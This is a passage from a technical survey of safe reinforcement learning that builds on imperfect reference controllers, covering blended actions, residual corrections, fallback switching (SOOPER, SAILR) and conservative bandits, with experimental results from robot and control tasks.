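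### Experiments with three crude controllers

The first test was a simulated cart that balances a pole. Cheng and colleagues designed a robust controller from a linear model whose masses and lengths were off by about 60%. They ran the algorithm with six random seeds for each blending weight λ. A weight near 4 gave the best learning. With smaller weights, rewards were low and varied widely between runs. Larger weights reduced the variance further, but rewards fell because the learner had too little room to improve. The cart's largest deviation also shrank as λ rose, as the theorem predicts. The controller could already keep the pole up despite its wrong model, so the experiment tested an inefficient reference policy more than a dangerous one.

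The second test used recordings of cars driving in a line along eight miles of public road. In each chain of five cars, the learner controlled the acceleration of the fourth, and the reward penalised fuel use and small gaps. The reference policy only accelerated at one fixed rate or braked at twice that rate, depending on the distances and speeds of the neighbouring cars. The best weight on the reference policy over six runs was about 5. There were few episodes, each ten seconds long, so a learner with a low weight did not have enough data to find a good policy. Since the other cars' movements were recorded, the car behind presumably could not react to the learner, which makes this an easier test than real traffic.

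The third task was a racing simulator with 29 sensor readings, where simple controllers for steering, acceleration and braking could complete a lap, but not quickly. Over five runs per setting, intermediate weights again did well, and a weight that changed during driving gave the fastest policy. Two other learning algorithms gave similar results to the first on the cart-pole and car-following tasks. On the race track, they never completed a lap without a reference policy, and the researchers left them out of the comparison.

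On the cart-pole, Cheng and colleagues also tried pre-training the learner on the reference policy before letting it learn freely. Rewards were lower than with blending and varied widely between runs. Pre-training gives the learner a good starting point but does not keep it there once noisy updates begin. Training with a penalty for distance from the reference policy also did worse than blending, even though the blended action is the solution to a penalised problem of that form. This is probably because a penalty does not moderate the commands sent to the machine.

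### Setting the weight from prediction error

The best fixed weight differs between tasks and should fall as the learner improves. CORE-RL can therefore set λ at every step from the learner's prediction error. The learner keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward from each situation and action. One step later it has received a reward r and can make a new estimate, so it can check the old one:

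δ = r + γ·Q(next step) − Q(this step)

λ = λ_max·(1 − e^(−C·|δ|))

The designer chooses the maximum weight λ_max and the sensitivity C. With λ_max at 10 and C at 1, an error of 0.1 gives a weight of about 1, and an error of 2 gives 8.6. The program calculates each weight from the previous step's error, because the current error depends on what happens next. In all three experiments this rule combined high rewards with low variance.

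The prediction error can mislead in several ways. An untrained learner may predict a reward of about zero everywhere. In a task that pays nothing until the end, those predictions look accurate at almost every step, so λ is close to zero when the learner has had the least training. A learner that correctly predicts its own poor performance also has a small error. Conversely, unpredictable rewards keep the error large, so the reference policy retains control long after the learner has become better than it. The one-step lag matters when conditions change suddenly, for example when a car reaches ice.

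The rule also relies on the prediction error, which does not directly measure the quality of the reference policy. The best weight in the steering example, v/b², depends on that quality as well as the learner's. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reasonable controller, and that they have not analysed "how bad of a control prior can be used while still aiding learning".

### Learning a separate weight for each situation

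Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) partly measured this in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*. In their method, RL-AR, a neural network outputs the reference policy's share of the blended action for each situation. The reference policy uses an inexact model to plan several steps ahead within safety limits, carries out the first step and then plans again. Before training, the researchers set the reference policy's share to at least 0.999 everywhere. The network then changes the share in whichever direction raises the estimated value of the blended action.

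Unlike a rule based on prediction error, this rule compares the two policies. If the learner finds the single best policy, the reference policy's share goes to zero and the bias disappears. The reference policy's share tends to stay high in rarely visited situations because they have little influence on the network. However, the network relies on the learner's value estimates, which are often too high for actions the learner has seldom tried. RL-AR limits this problem by using the lower of two estimates.

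Tian and colleagues simulated a cart-pole, a chemical reactor and two versions of blood glucose control. The reference policy's model was wrong in all four tasks. In the simpler glucose task, two of the model's parameters were about three times too large. The table gives the number of failed episodes among the first 100, averaged over five runs.

| | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Cart-pole |
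|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned correction added to the reference policy | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Learner alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

The reference policy never failed on its own, so blending preserved its safety and improved on its performance. The final policies clearly outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks, and matched or beat a learner trained without regard to safety. In a separate comparison, three other learners pre-trained on the same inexact model all failed less often than they had without pre-training, but only one avoided failure altogether, and only on the simpler glucose task.

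To find out how wrong the reference policy could be, Tian and colleagues varied two properties of the simulated patient: the rate at which insulin leaves the blood and the rate at which its effect wears off. Failures appeared only when both rates were at or below about three eighths of the values in the model, and the reference policy caused all of them. The reference policy's share of the blended action then fell quickly, and the system recovered once the learner had become good enough to correct it. A real patient would already have been harmed by then. The experiment covers only two parameters of one task, so the result is a tolerance for that controller, not a general rule.

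### Disagreement and distance from danger

Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025) measured the learner's uncertainty differently in *CHEQ-ing the Box*. Their algorithm, CHEQ, trains several networks to predict future reward and gives the learner less weight where the predictions disagree. This should help with the untrained learner that looks accurate, because networks with different random starting values tend to disagree until they have seen data. The networks can still agree on a wrong answer if they share a bias.

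CHEQ also trains the learner on its own action instead of the blended one, and gives it the current blending weight so that it can learn to compensate. According to Cramer and colleagues, CORE-RL trains on the blended action, which makes learning brittle when the blend differs greatly from the learner's proposal. The learner can find the best final action and output it, but blending then pulls that action towards the reference policy.

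The task was to polish a curved, 3D-printed bridge with a robot arm at a steady force and speed. The reference policy followed a path through seven points with a fixed, deliberately untuned stiffness. In simulation, CHEQ failed 56 times, while a learner without a reference policy or safety limits failed more than 6,000 times. The same learner with safety limits did not learn the task, because its episodes kept ending early. On the real arm, CHEQ polished well after eight hours of training and five failures. The learner's share was then only about 0.2, equivalent to a λ of 4, and further training brought no improvement.

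Early in training, the weight jumped from step to step. This had not mattered in simulation, but it made the real arm chatter and added noise to its force sensor. Cramer and colleagues smoothed the weight by averaging the disagreement over ten steps. They offer no theoretical guarantee of safety.

Other recent methods set the blending weight by how dangerous the learner's action is rather than by the learner's uncertainty. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) adds only as much of a safe controller's action as is needed to keep the next state within limits with high probability, and adds none if the learner's action is already safe.

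Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for such a share in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. Suppose a safety margin must stay above zero, and the learner's action gives an average margin of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the designer wants the average to be at least two standard deviations above zero, the learner's risk-adjusted margin (the average minus two standard deviations) is −0.1, which is 0.1 too low. A reference action with a margin of 0.3 is 0.4 better than that, so its share should be 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The blend then has an average margin of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.075, which just meets the requirement.

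These quantities are hard to estimate during learning, so their algorithm, AutoSafe, uses a simpler curve with the same general shape:

w = (e^(p·(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

The margin m is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary, and the learner adjusts the sharpness p. With p at 5, the reference policy's share of the blended action is 0.08 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.60 at a margin of 0.1. At the boundary, the reference policy takes over completely. The learner's random exploration shrinks as the reference policy's share grows, and its variance is 16% of the usual level when the share is 0.60.

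Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a version of RL-AR that apparently used a simpler reference policy than the original. The RL-AR version averaged about 47,000 safety violations per run on a simulated quadrotor, with enormous variation between runs, and 961 on a four-legged robot. Violations rose sharply as the reference policy's share of the action fell, which the researchers attribute to training the blending weight only for performance. AutoSafe had no violations in the main comparison. It averaged one per run on each of these two robots when the boundary was moved out to the edge of the region from which the reference policy can recover.

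Another experiment gave the reference policy the wrong goal. It steered a cart towards the centre of the track, while the task was to balance the pole 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. AutoSafe learned a higher sharpness when the two goals were further apart, so the reference policy had less influence except close to the boundary. AutoSafe can thus learn to discount an inefficient reference policy, but it has no similar way to correct the boundary, which engineers calculate from the same model as the reference policy. Cao and colleagues accept that an inaccurate or over-cautious model can still restrict exploration and performance.

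## Learning a correction on top of a flawed controller

A blend keeps some of the reference policy's error for as long as that policy has any weight. Residual policy learning removes this bias by applying the controller's action π₀(s) in full and adding a learned correction f(s). If the best steering angle is 10 degrees and the controller steers 4, the learner has to output 6.

### Training the correction

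When the learner outputs f(s), the machine carries out π₀(s) + f(s) and moves to a new situation. The controller can be treated as part of the machine, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm for numerical actions can learn f as an ordinary policy. The algorithm adjusts only the learner's network, so it doesn't need access to the controller's internals. Silver and colleagues used hand-written rules, a planner and a lookup table of stored actions as controllers.

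Silver and colleagues trained one network to choose the correction and another, the value network, to predict the total future reward of each action. They took two precautions at the start of training. First, they set the last layer of the correction network to zero, so that the correction was zero everywhere and the machine initially did what the controller would have done. Second, they held the correction fixed and trained only the value network until its error fell below a threshold. The algorithm shifts the correction in whichever direction raises the predicted reward, so poor predictions can make the machine perform worse even when the controller is perfect.

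### What the controller's error changes

Let π₀ be the flawed controller and π* the best policy. Adding the correction f = π* − π₀ to π₀ gives π* exactly, however bad π₀ is. An unrestricted correction can therefore produce any policy from a flawed controller. Even if the controller is blind, the corrected policy can take actions that the controller never takes, which a KL penalty toward the controller would exclude.

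The controller's error affects where the learner starts and what it tries first. Early corrections are small, so the learner initially stays close to the controller's own route. If that route sometimes reaches the goal, the learner collects rewards from the start, but if it never comes near the goal, the learner may search in the wrong place for a long time.

Practical limits can also restrict which actions the learner can reach. If commands run from −1 to 1 and the controller commands −1, reversing it to 1 takes a correction of 2. A correction network whose output stops at 1 can only bring the command to 0. The learner also can't cancel an action that it can't predict. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) deals with this by giving the correction network the reference policy's action as an input.

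### Experiments with flawed controllers

Silver and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds per task. In the block-pushing task, the controller designed for a friction coefficient of 1.0 succeeded about 45% of the time when the coefficient was 0.18. Adding a learned correction raised success to 100%. Learning from scratch also reached 100% after a similar amount of training, but the controller helped earlier in training. After a million simulator steps, the corrected controller could do the task, while the robot trained from scratch did not yet touch the block.

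The controller made more difference in a task where the robot had to pick up a hook and use it to drag a block within reach. The controller was nearly perfect when it knew the positions of both objects, but random errors in those positions cut its success rate to about 15%. The learned correction raised this to about 80%. Learning from scratch had a negligible success rate, because the only reward came at the end of a long sequence of actions that random exploration almost never completes.

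Silver and colleagues also tested whether the controller helps only by guiding exploration. They trained another learner that sometimes took the controller's action during training, sometimes a random one, and otherwise its own, but whose final policy did not include the controller. If guided exploration were the only benefit, this learner should have done as well as the residual one.

The comparison method, which chose at every step whether to take the controller's action or the learner's, came close to the residual learner on ordinary block pushing. On the noisy hook task, it only began to succeed after five million steps, long after the residual learner had reached 80% success. The researchers suggest that the controller dropped the hook too often to be a useful guide. Choosing again at every step probably contributed too, since it seldom let the controller finish a long sequence of actions.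 Either way, most of the benefit on this task came from keeping the controller's action and learning only a correction to it.

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) tried the same idea on a real robot arm. The arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-built controller moved the gripper to the right place but took no account of how the blocks would react. When the standing blocks were straight, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials, with or without a learned correction. When they were tilted by up to 20 degrees, it succeeded in 2 of 20 trials with the controller alone and in 15 of 20 with a correction learned in about three hours. The robot had learned to nudge the blocks into line, which is very hard to program by hand.

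Johannink and colleagues then added a constant bias to the commands, as a faulty actuator might. In simulation, the original controller's performance fell steeply as the bias grew, while the corrected controller's performance stayed level. On the real robot, success still rose during training at every bias they tried. A constant bias is easy for this method to correct because the same correction cancels it everywhere.

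### Performance can fall before it improves

These results describe policies at the end of training, but during training the learner can do worse than the controller it started from. In Silver and colleagues' first experiment and in later ones, performance dropped early and then recovered. They attribute the drop to poor value estimates. Training the value network for longer made the drop smaller but hardly changed the total training time, so they left the drop in their published results.

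In a simulator the drop does no harm, but on a real machine it could mean broken parts or injuries. Better final results therefore don't show that learning was safer. In the tests by Tian and colleagues in the previous section, adding a learned correction led to failures on all four tasks, although the controller alone never failed. Johannink and colleagues found that their residual learner stayed within a narrower range of situations than one trained from scratch, which is encouraging, but they did not report how often either did damage while learning.

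Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the cause more closely. An ordinary learner's policy and value estimates both start out bad and improve together, whereas a residual learner starts with a competent policy and a value network that has not been trained on it. Ma and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the rewards that the reference policy actually earned, and found that the error fell briefly and then grew rapidly. When they first recorded the reference policy and trained on those recordings alongside new experience, the error fell quickly and stayed low. Without recordings, the learner failed completely on the hardest of their three tasks. They settled on 20,000 recorded steps.

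A separate period of value training, like the one Silver and colleagues used, did not help further and often slowed learning. This was because the learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards random behaviour and penalises predictable behaviour. A correction that starts near zero with almost no variation is very predictable, so the penalty was around ten times the size of the task reward, and the value estimates collapsed far below the true returns. Removing the penalty during this period prevented the collapse, but it meant the network was trained for a different objective from the one used in the next stage.

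The same precaution can work well with another algorithm. In *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021), Yoneda, Schaff and colleagues held the correction at zero for a million simulated steps while they trained the value network. They then started with corrections that averaged zero and varied little, and found that this greatly improved training. An engineer therefore has to check that the precautions suit the algorithm and each other.

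Accurate predictions for the controller's own actions are also not quite enough, because the learner must find out which changes to those actions would improve them. A controller that always responds to a situation in the same way provides no examples of the alternatives, so some trial and error is needed. *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025) reports that too much random variation in the correction caused early failures, while too little limited the improvement.

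### Capping the correction

Longer value training and small initial corrections make harm less likely but do not limit how much can occur. Keeping every correction between −c and c does limit the harm, but it also prevents the learner from repairing any error in the controller's command larger than c.

The one-state machine from the earlier sections illustrates this trade-off. Its deviation follows x′ = x + u, and the controller commands u = −3x. Suppose that a faulty actuator adds 4 to every command. With a correction f, the deviation follows

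x′ = −2x + 4 + f

With no correction, the deviation settles at 2. The ideal correction, −4, brings it to zero. If the correction's size is capped at c, the best correction leaves a deviation of (4 − c)/2, or zero if c is at least 4. The worst correction pushes in the same direction as the fault and leaves a deviation of (4 + c)/2.

| Cap c | Deviation with the best correction | Deviation with the worst correction |
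|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 6.0 |

If the machine causes damage at any deviation above 3, the largest safe cap is 2. With that cap, the learner can't cause damage however bad its value estimates are, but it can remove only half of the controller's deviation. Removing all of it would require a cap of 4, which would let a badly trained correction cause damage.

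Fully repairing a fault of size d requires a cap of at least d, and staying within a safe limit L requires a cap of at most 2L − d. A cap can meet both requirements only if d is no greater than L. In this example, the controller's own deviation, d/2, must then be no more than half the safe limit, so a cap works best on a controller that is already comfortably safe.

The calculation also depends on the model. If the true input gain is 0.4 instead of 1, the controller pulls the machine back only a tenth as strongly. Even without the actuator fault, a correction of 2 could then hold the machine at a deviation of 4, compared with 1 if the model were right. At a gain of 0.3 the controller is unstable, and a correction capped at 2 can bring the machine back only from deviations below 6, because the controller's error grows with the deviation while the cap stays fixed.

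In *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow*, Yang and Das (2026) compared three caps on the correction in simulation. A tiny magnetic robot had to push a cell along a curve while the surrounding liquid flowed at a changing speed. They trained one correction for each cap, set as a share of the robot's top speed, and tested each over 20 episodes. With a 5% cap, the robot succeeded in 10% of episodes and covered an average of 30% of the route. With a 15% cap, it covered the whole route on average. With a 30% cap, it succeeded in 85% of episodes, and its successful runs followed the curve slightly more accurately than those at 15%. Raising the cap from 15% to 30% therefore made the robot less reliable, but not less precise when it succeeded. With only one trained correction per cap, some of the difference may be chance.

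Yang and Das also switched the correction off until the robot touched the cell. The controller already handled the approach well, so a learner could only have made it worse. An engineer who knows where a controller is wrong can likewise confine the learning to those situations.

A small cap can slow learning as well as limit its result. Researchers often scale corrections to about a tenth of the normal action range, which makes their effect hard for the value network to detect. Ma and colleagues found that normalising the signals inside the network roughly doubled its sensitivity to the correction. With this change and the recordings of the reference policy, their method reached 90% success on the hardest task about six times faster than an earlier residual method. But a cap can also help learning, because a smaller range leaves less to search. *SPAR* (2026) analyses the trade-off between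 faster learning and the error that remains when the best action lies outside the range, and sets the range from the sizes of the corrections in recorded data.

### Corrections to pretrained robot policies

Recent work applies the method to large neural networks instead of hand-built controllers. A vision-language-action model learns from large collections of demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It can attempt many tasks but often fails when the camera, the objects or the layout of the table differ from those in its training. Training the whole network further can be unstable or make it lose skills it had already learned, so researchers freeze it and train a small network to correct its actions. In *Dejavu* (2025), a small network that chose the whole action without the frozen model's suggestion did worse than one that only corrected that suggestion.

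Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, trained such a correction to a frozen model on a real robot arm, using eight tasks such as opening a drawer and hanging up a mug. Their system, FIND, starts the correction at zero, caps its size and checks it before each action. For the check, it averages ten value estimates to predict the result of the frozen model's action with and without the correction. The robot applies the correction only if the predicted gain exceeds a threshold.

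Average success over five runs rose from 55% to 71.9%, and removing the check made the improvement much smaller. But the check relies on the same value estimates that cause the early drop in performance, so it is likely to be least reliable during that drop.

A person had to intervene 30 times in one six-hour run of 456 episodes, mostly because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. Fang and colleagues explain that the frozen model recovered poorly from these positions because it had seen few of them in training. A small correction can adjust a grasp, but it probably can't produce a recovery that the model has never learned. They report no intervention count for the frozen model alone, so it is unclear whether learning made these accidents more or less common.

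Training in simulation avoids accidents during learning. *VLaRL* (2026) trains the correction to a frozen model entirely in simulation, then transfers it to the real robot. However, the correction may fit the simulator's errors. Yoneda and colleagues trained corrections in simulation for a three-fingered robot that moves a cube, then used them on the real robot without further training. When the task was to lift the cube to a fixed point, the correction to the simplest controller cut the average penalty in simulation from 532 to 123. On the real robot, where scores are on a different scale, it raised the average penalty from about 28,800 to 36,400. Corrections to a better controller, which planned its movements, mostly helped on the real robot. Each average covers only ten episodes, and the results varied widely.

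### When the reward leaves something out

So far the harm has come from bad estimates of the right reward. A well-trained correction can also do harm if the reward omits something that matters.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models*, give a mild example. A simulated robot had to grasp a wrench, fit it onto a nut and turn it. The researchers trained a separate correction for each stage, with a fixed reward for completing it. Each stage improved on its own, but the full task improved little, because a weak grasp earned as much as a firm one and then failed at the next stage. They then multiplied each reward by the predicted chance that the next stage would succeed. Success on the full task rose from 54.5% to 85.6%, although the stages' own success rates barely changed.

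In another study, the omission made the robot rougher than it had been with its original controller. Mostafa, El-Fakharany and Khaled (2026), in *Predict the Swing, Match the Speed*, simulated a robot for oil rigs that catches a hanging pipe, steadies it and guides it into the pipe below. A full-sized pipe is nearly ten metres long and can weigh more than a tonne. The controller predicts the pipe's swing and moves the robot's head alongside the pipe at the same speed, so that they meet gently before two clamps close.

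The first learned correction reduced the speed of contact by 18%. It also closed the clamps early, which made them land with 22% more force. Training episodes ended as soon as the robot had caught the pipe, so training did little to discourage what happened afterwards. If the designers' true reward gives enough weight to that force, this is reward hacking.

Mostafa and colleagues smoothed the correction over time, extended each episode until the pipe was steady over its target, and subtracted the highest force in the episode from the reward. With these changes, the correction lowered contact speed by 27% and peak force by 22% compared with the controller alone. The controller placed the pipe successfully in all 200 test jobs both with and without the correction, so the success rate does not show this improvement.

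The final design also caps corrections to the position of the robot's head at 2 centimetres in each direction. The timing of the clamps is a separate output, so this cap would not by itself prevent a clamp from closing too soon. Engineers need to limit every output through which a correction can do harm, and small changes in timing can matter as much as large changes in position.

### Adding the correction to the reward

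Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, apply the residual idea to the reward instead of the action, so it also works for actions that are not numbers. They start from a reference policy whose original reward is unknown and want to add a new requirement, such as making a running robot also move sideways. The learner maximises

r_new + ω·log π₀(a|s) − α·log π(a|s)

The first term is the reward for the new requirement. The second favours actions that are likely under the reference policy, with weight ω, and the third encourages variety, with weight α. If both weights equal β, the last two terms sum, on average, to −β·KL(π‖π₀), the usual KL penalty.

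The second term can replace the missing reward if the reference policy maximises its original reward plus a bonus for variety. Such a policy gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its value, so the logarithm of the probability measures how good the action is compared with the alternatives. The learner can then optimise the old and new rewards together without being given the old one. If the reference policy is flawed, its probabilities also encode its mistakes, and the learner treats those mistakes as part of the goal.

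Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots. The table shows the average total of the old and new rewards for the best of five training runs.

| | Cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, unchanged | 5,357 | 5,134 | 4,875 |
| KL penalty (equal weights) | 5,419 | 3,864 | 4,019 |
| Separate weights | 5,488 | 4,401 | 5,568 |
| Trained on both rewards directly | 5,556 | 5,143 | 6,185 |

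Separate weights did better than the KL penalty on all three robots, though the difference on the cheetah was small compared with the variation between episodes. The strength of the anchoring also differed between the two versions. On the ant, the separate weight on the reference policy was 0.01, a hundred times the weight in the KL version, so the stronger anchoring could explain much of the gain.

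On the hopper, both methods earned less total reward than the unchanged reference policy. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to reference policies that are not optimal in the way the theory assumes.

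## Returning to a cautious policy when the learner may cause harm

A cap on corrections restricts the learner equally everywhere, even when there is nothing nearby to hit, whereas fallback restricts it only when a pessimistic forecast shows that continuing could exceed a safety budget. Some systems ask a person for help at that point, but most rely on the reference policy alone, so that policy has to be safe even if it is slow.

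The race car from the first section learned with SOOPER, an algorithm that Wendl and colleagues built around this rule. Hitting a tyre uses up more of the run's budget when the car has more kinetic energy, so a hard crash counts for more than a light touch. Each step outside the arena also uses up a fixed amount.

### Forecasting the worst case

SOOPER keeps a set of plausible models of how the machine responds to commands. A model f belongs to the set if its predictions stay close enough to the best estimate μ:

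|f(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ z·σ(s,a)

Here σ is the uncertainty about what action a will do in situation s, and z sets how many multiples of σ to allow. The initial set of models can come from a simulator with an error bound, or from recorded data. After each run, the algorithm updates the estimate and drops the models that no longer fit. In practice, Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks and use their disagreement as σ.

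The ideal forecast would be the reference policy's cost under the worst model in the set, but searching for that model takes too much computation. SOOPER instead simulates the reference policy with the best-estimate model and adds an uncertainty penalty, κ·σ, to the cost of every step. Wendl and colleagues prove that if κ is large enough, this forecast is at least as high as the cost under the worst model. The κ in their proof is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

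### One switching decision

At each step, the learner proposes an action. The program forecasts the cost Q of taking that action once and then following the reference policy. It lets the learner act if

C + γᵗ·Q(s,a) < d

where C is the discounted cost so far, t is the number of steps taken and d is the budget. Otherwise the reference policy takes over for the rest of the run.

Suppose the budget is 5 and the car has a cost of 2 after ten steps. The learner first proposes to steer towards a gap between two tyres, and at the next step it proposes to drive into the gap.

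| | Steer towards the gap | Enter the gap | Enter the gap, in a later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Forecast from the best estimate | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Charge for uncertainty | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Forecast after discounting | 2.71 | 3.13 | 2.24 |
| Total | 4.71 | 5.13 | 4.24 |
| In control | Learner | Reference policy | Learner |

The second action fails the check only because of the penalty for uncertainty. Without it, the total would be 3.34. In the later run, more data have halved the penalty, so the same action passes.

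The reference policy can take over safely at the gap because the previous check included the harm that doing so could cause. The total was 4.71 under the worst plausible model. Each successful check ensures that the reference policy can take over safely at the next step, and the first check relies on the reference policy being within the harm limit from the start. The learner can therefore enter situations that the reference policy would avoid, provided that the reference policy can recover from them without exceeding the limit.

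The guarantee is that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost of every training run stays within the budget. The actual cost of an unlucky run can still exceed it. Discounting also gives late accidents little weight. With γ at 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts for about 5% as much as one at the start.

### Learning to need the reference policy less

SOOPER trains the learner in simulated runs of the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated run ends when the reference policy would take over on the real machine. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the reference policy would earn from there.

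For example, suppose the learner has earned 4 when the run ends, and the reference policy would earn at least 3 more. The run is worth 7. If another route earns 9 without handing over to the reference policy, training favours that route. If every such route earns less than 7, training favours handing over.

Wendl and colleagues also tried training without these early endings. Costs remained high on the cart-pole and race car tasks because the learner had no feedback about which of its actions triggered the reference policy. With early endings, the reference policy took over less and less often.

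The learner also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. The switching rule still applies to these visits on the real machine. The data they produce reduce the penalty for uncertainty, so the learner can go further in later runs.

Over N runs, the total reward lost relative to the best safe policy grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the machine. If Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), the average loss per run falls towards zero.

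### Errors in reward and errors in safety

The safety guarantee allows the reference policy's reward to be arbitrarily low, but requires its expected cost, measured from the situations where runs start, to stay within the budget under every model in the initial set.

To reach the best safe policy, the learner also needs a reference policy that, from every situation, incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would. Suppose the best route has cost 2 so far and would cost 1 more, but the reference policy would add 4 if it took over there. The total of 6 would exceed a budget of 5, so the check fails however much data the learner collects. The learner stays safe, but it can find only the best of the routes from which the reference policy can always recover. A reference policy that is miscalibrated in difficult situations can therefore reduce reward permanently.

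The proof about learning speed also assumes that the reference policy is random enough to try every action. For a command between −1 and 1, reducing the standard deviation of the reference policy's actions from 1 to 0.5 multiplies one constant in the bound by about 200. A reference policy that rarely tries some actions therefore weakens the guarantee on reward but not the guarantee on safety.

The safety guarantee can fail in two ways. The first is that the reference policy exceeds the budget under a plausible model. If its expected cost from the start could be 6 and the budget is 5, switching to it doesn't keep the run within budget. Making the forecast more pessimistic would only bring in the unsafe policy sooner.

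The second is that the true dynamics lie outside the set. Suppose the tyres grip the ground less than any plausible model allows, so steering towards the gap and then handing over costs 4 instead of 3. The true total is then 5.62, but the check still gives 4.71 and lets the learner continue. In the theory, each new set contains only models that were in all the earlier ones, so once the algorithm wrongly excludes the true model, it can never add it back. Like a stability margin, the guarantee depends on a correct bound on the model's error.

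### Experiments with SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the physics changed between training the reference policy and learning from it. They compared it with SAILR, an earlier fallback method, and with CRPO and primal-dual optimisation, two standard methods that seek reward while trying to meet a cost limit but don't guarantee meeting it during learning. Every method started from the same reference policy and ran with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. On each task, it matched or beat the reward of every other method that stayed within the limit.

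In another experiment, the researchers trained the reference policy on two million recorded steps from a task in which a robot moves to a goal while avoiding hazards. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and outperformed the other methods.

The real race car received 60 commands a second. Across five seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, while the reward roughly doubled. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a reference policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. SOOPER also improved on that policy without exceeding the limit.

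To test how much the quality of the reference policy matters, the researchers trained three reference policies with different degrees of caution for a harder navigation task. The policies earned different rewards at first, but SOOPER reached near-optimal performance from all three. It also stayed safe when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands between −1 and 1, although the reference policies were trained without these disturbances.

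A reference policy that encodes some knowledge of the task can still speed up learning. Wendl and colleagues compared two fallback policies on a task with a goal half the usual size. One had been trained on the larger goal, and the other was a hand-written rule that only braked. When both learners started from the trained policy, the one that fell back on braking stayed safe but learned more slowly. Learners that started from scratch did not solve the task within 200 episodes, even when they fell back on the trained policy.

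The three reference policies in the caution test were all safe. The results are good evidence that SOOPER tolerates a reference policy with a low reward, but they do not show how badly it fails with an unsafe one.

### Comparing the learner's risk with the reference policy's

SAILR, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), uses a relative test instead of a fixed budget. It estimates the probability that the machine will become unsafe if it takes the learner's action and then follows the reference policy, and subtracts the probability that it will become unsafe if it follows the reference policy immediately. If the difference exceeds a threshold η, the reference policy takes over.

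SAILR helps when the reference policy is itself unsafe. Suppose the car is skidding and the reference policy would crash with probability 0.9. A fixed limit on risk would still hand control to the reference policy, but SAILR lets the learner try any action that is not clearly worse than the reference policy's. The reference policy therefore has to be safe from the start of a run, but not from every situation the car might reach.

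The probability of harm during training is at most

p₀ + (η + e)/(1 − γ)

where p₀ is the estimated probability that the reference policy fails from the start, and e allows for error in the estimates. If p₀ is 1%, η and e are both 0.0005 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 11%. Small errors at each step can add up to much more risk than the reference policy had on its own.

The learner loses at most 2P/(1 − γ) in reward, plus whatever it loses through imperfect training. P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. If each step earns at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the total reward is at most 100, and a P of 5% could reduce it by 10. Wendl and colleagues point out that SAILR gives no conditions that ensure P shrinks during learning.

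During training, SAILR treats each intervention as the end of the run and gives the learner a reward of −1, which is meant to produce a final policy that is safe without the fallback. In simulations of a running robot, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer safety violations than standard methods. But one version, which used a crude rule about the height of part of the robot, had no violations in training and was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the fallback. A lack of violations in training can therefore reflect the fallback's safety more than the learner's. Wagener and colleagues suggest that the height rule sometimes rejected every available action, so the learner could not learn how to avoid an intervention.

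### Guaranteeing a share of the reference policy's reward

When a task has no separate measure of harm, designers can require the learner to earn a minimum share of the reference policy's reward. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but whose revenue must never fall more than 10% below its current level. The reference policy always shows the existing page. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and learns their average rewards by trying them.

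Let μ₀ be the existing page's average reward and α the share that the company can afford to lose. The rule is

total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t, for every t

Each time the company shows the existing page, it adds αμ₀ to a reserve. If μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, that is 0.05 per round. A new page might earn nothing, which would take 0.45 from the reserve, so the company has to show the existing page nine times before its first experiment. After that, the algorithm shows a new page only if a pessimistic estimate of the reserve would stay at or above zero.

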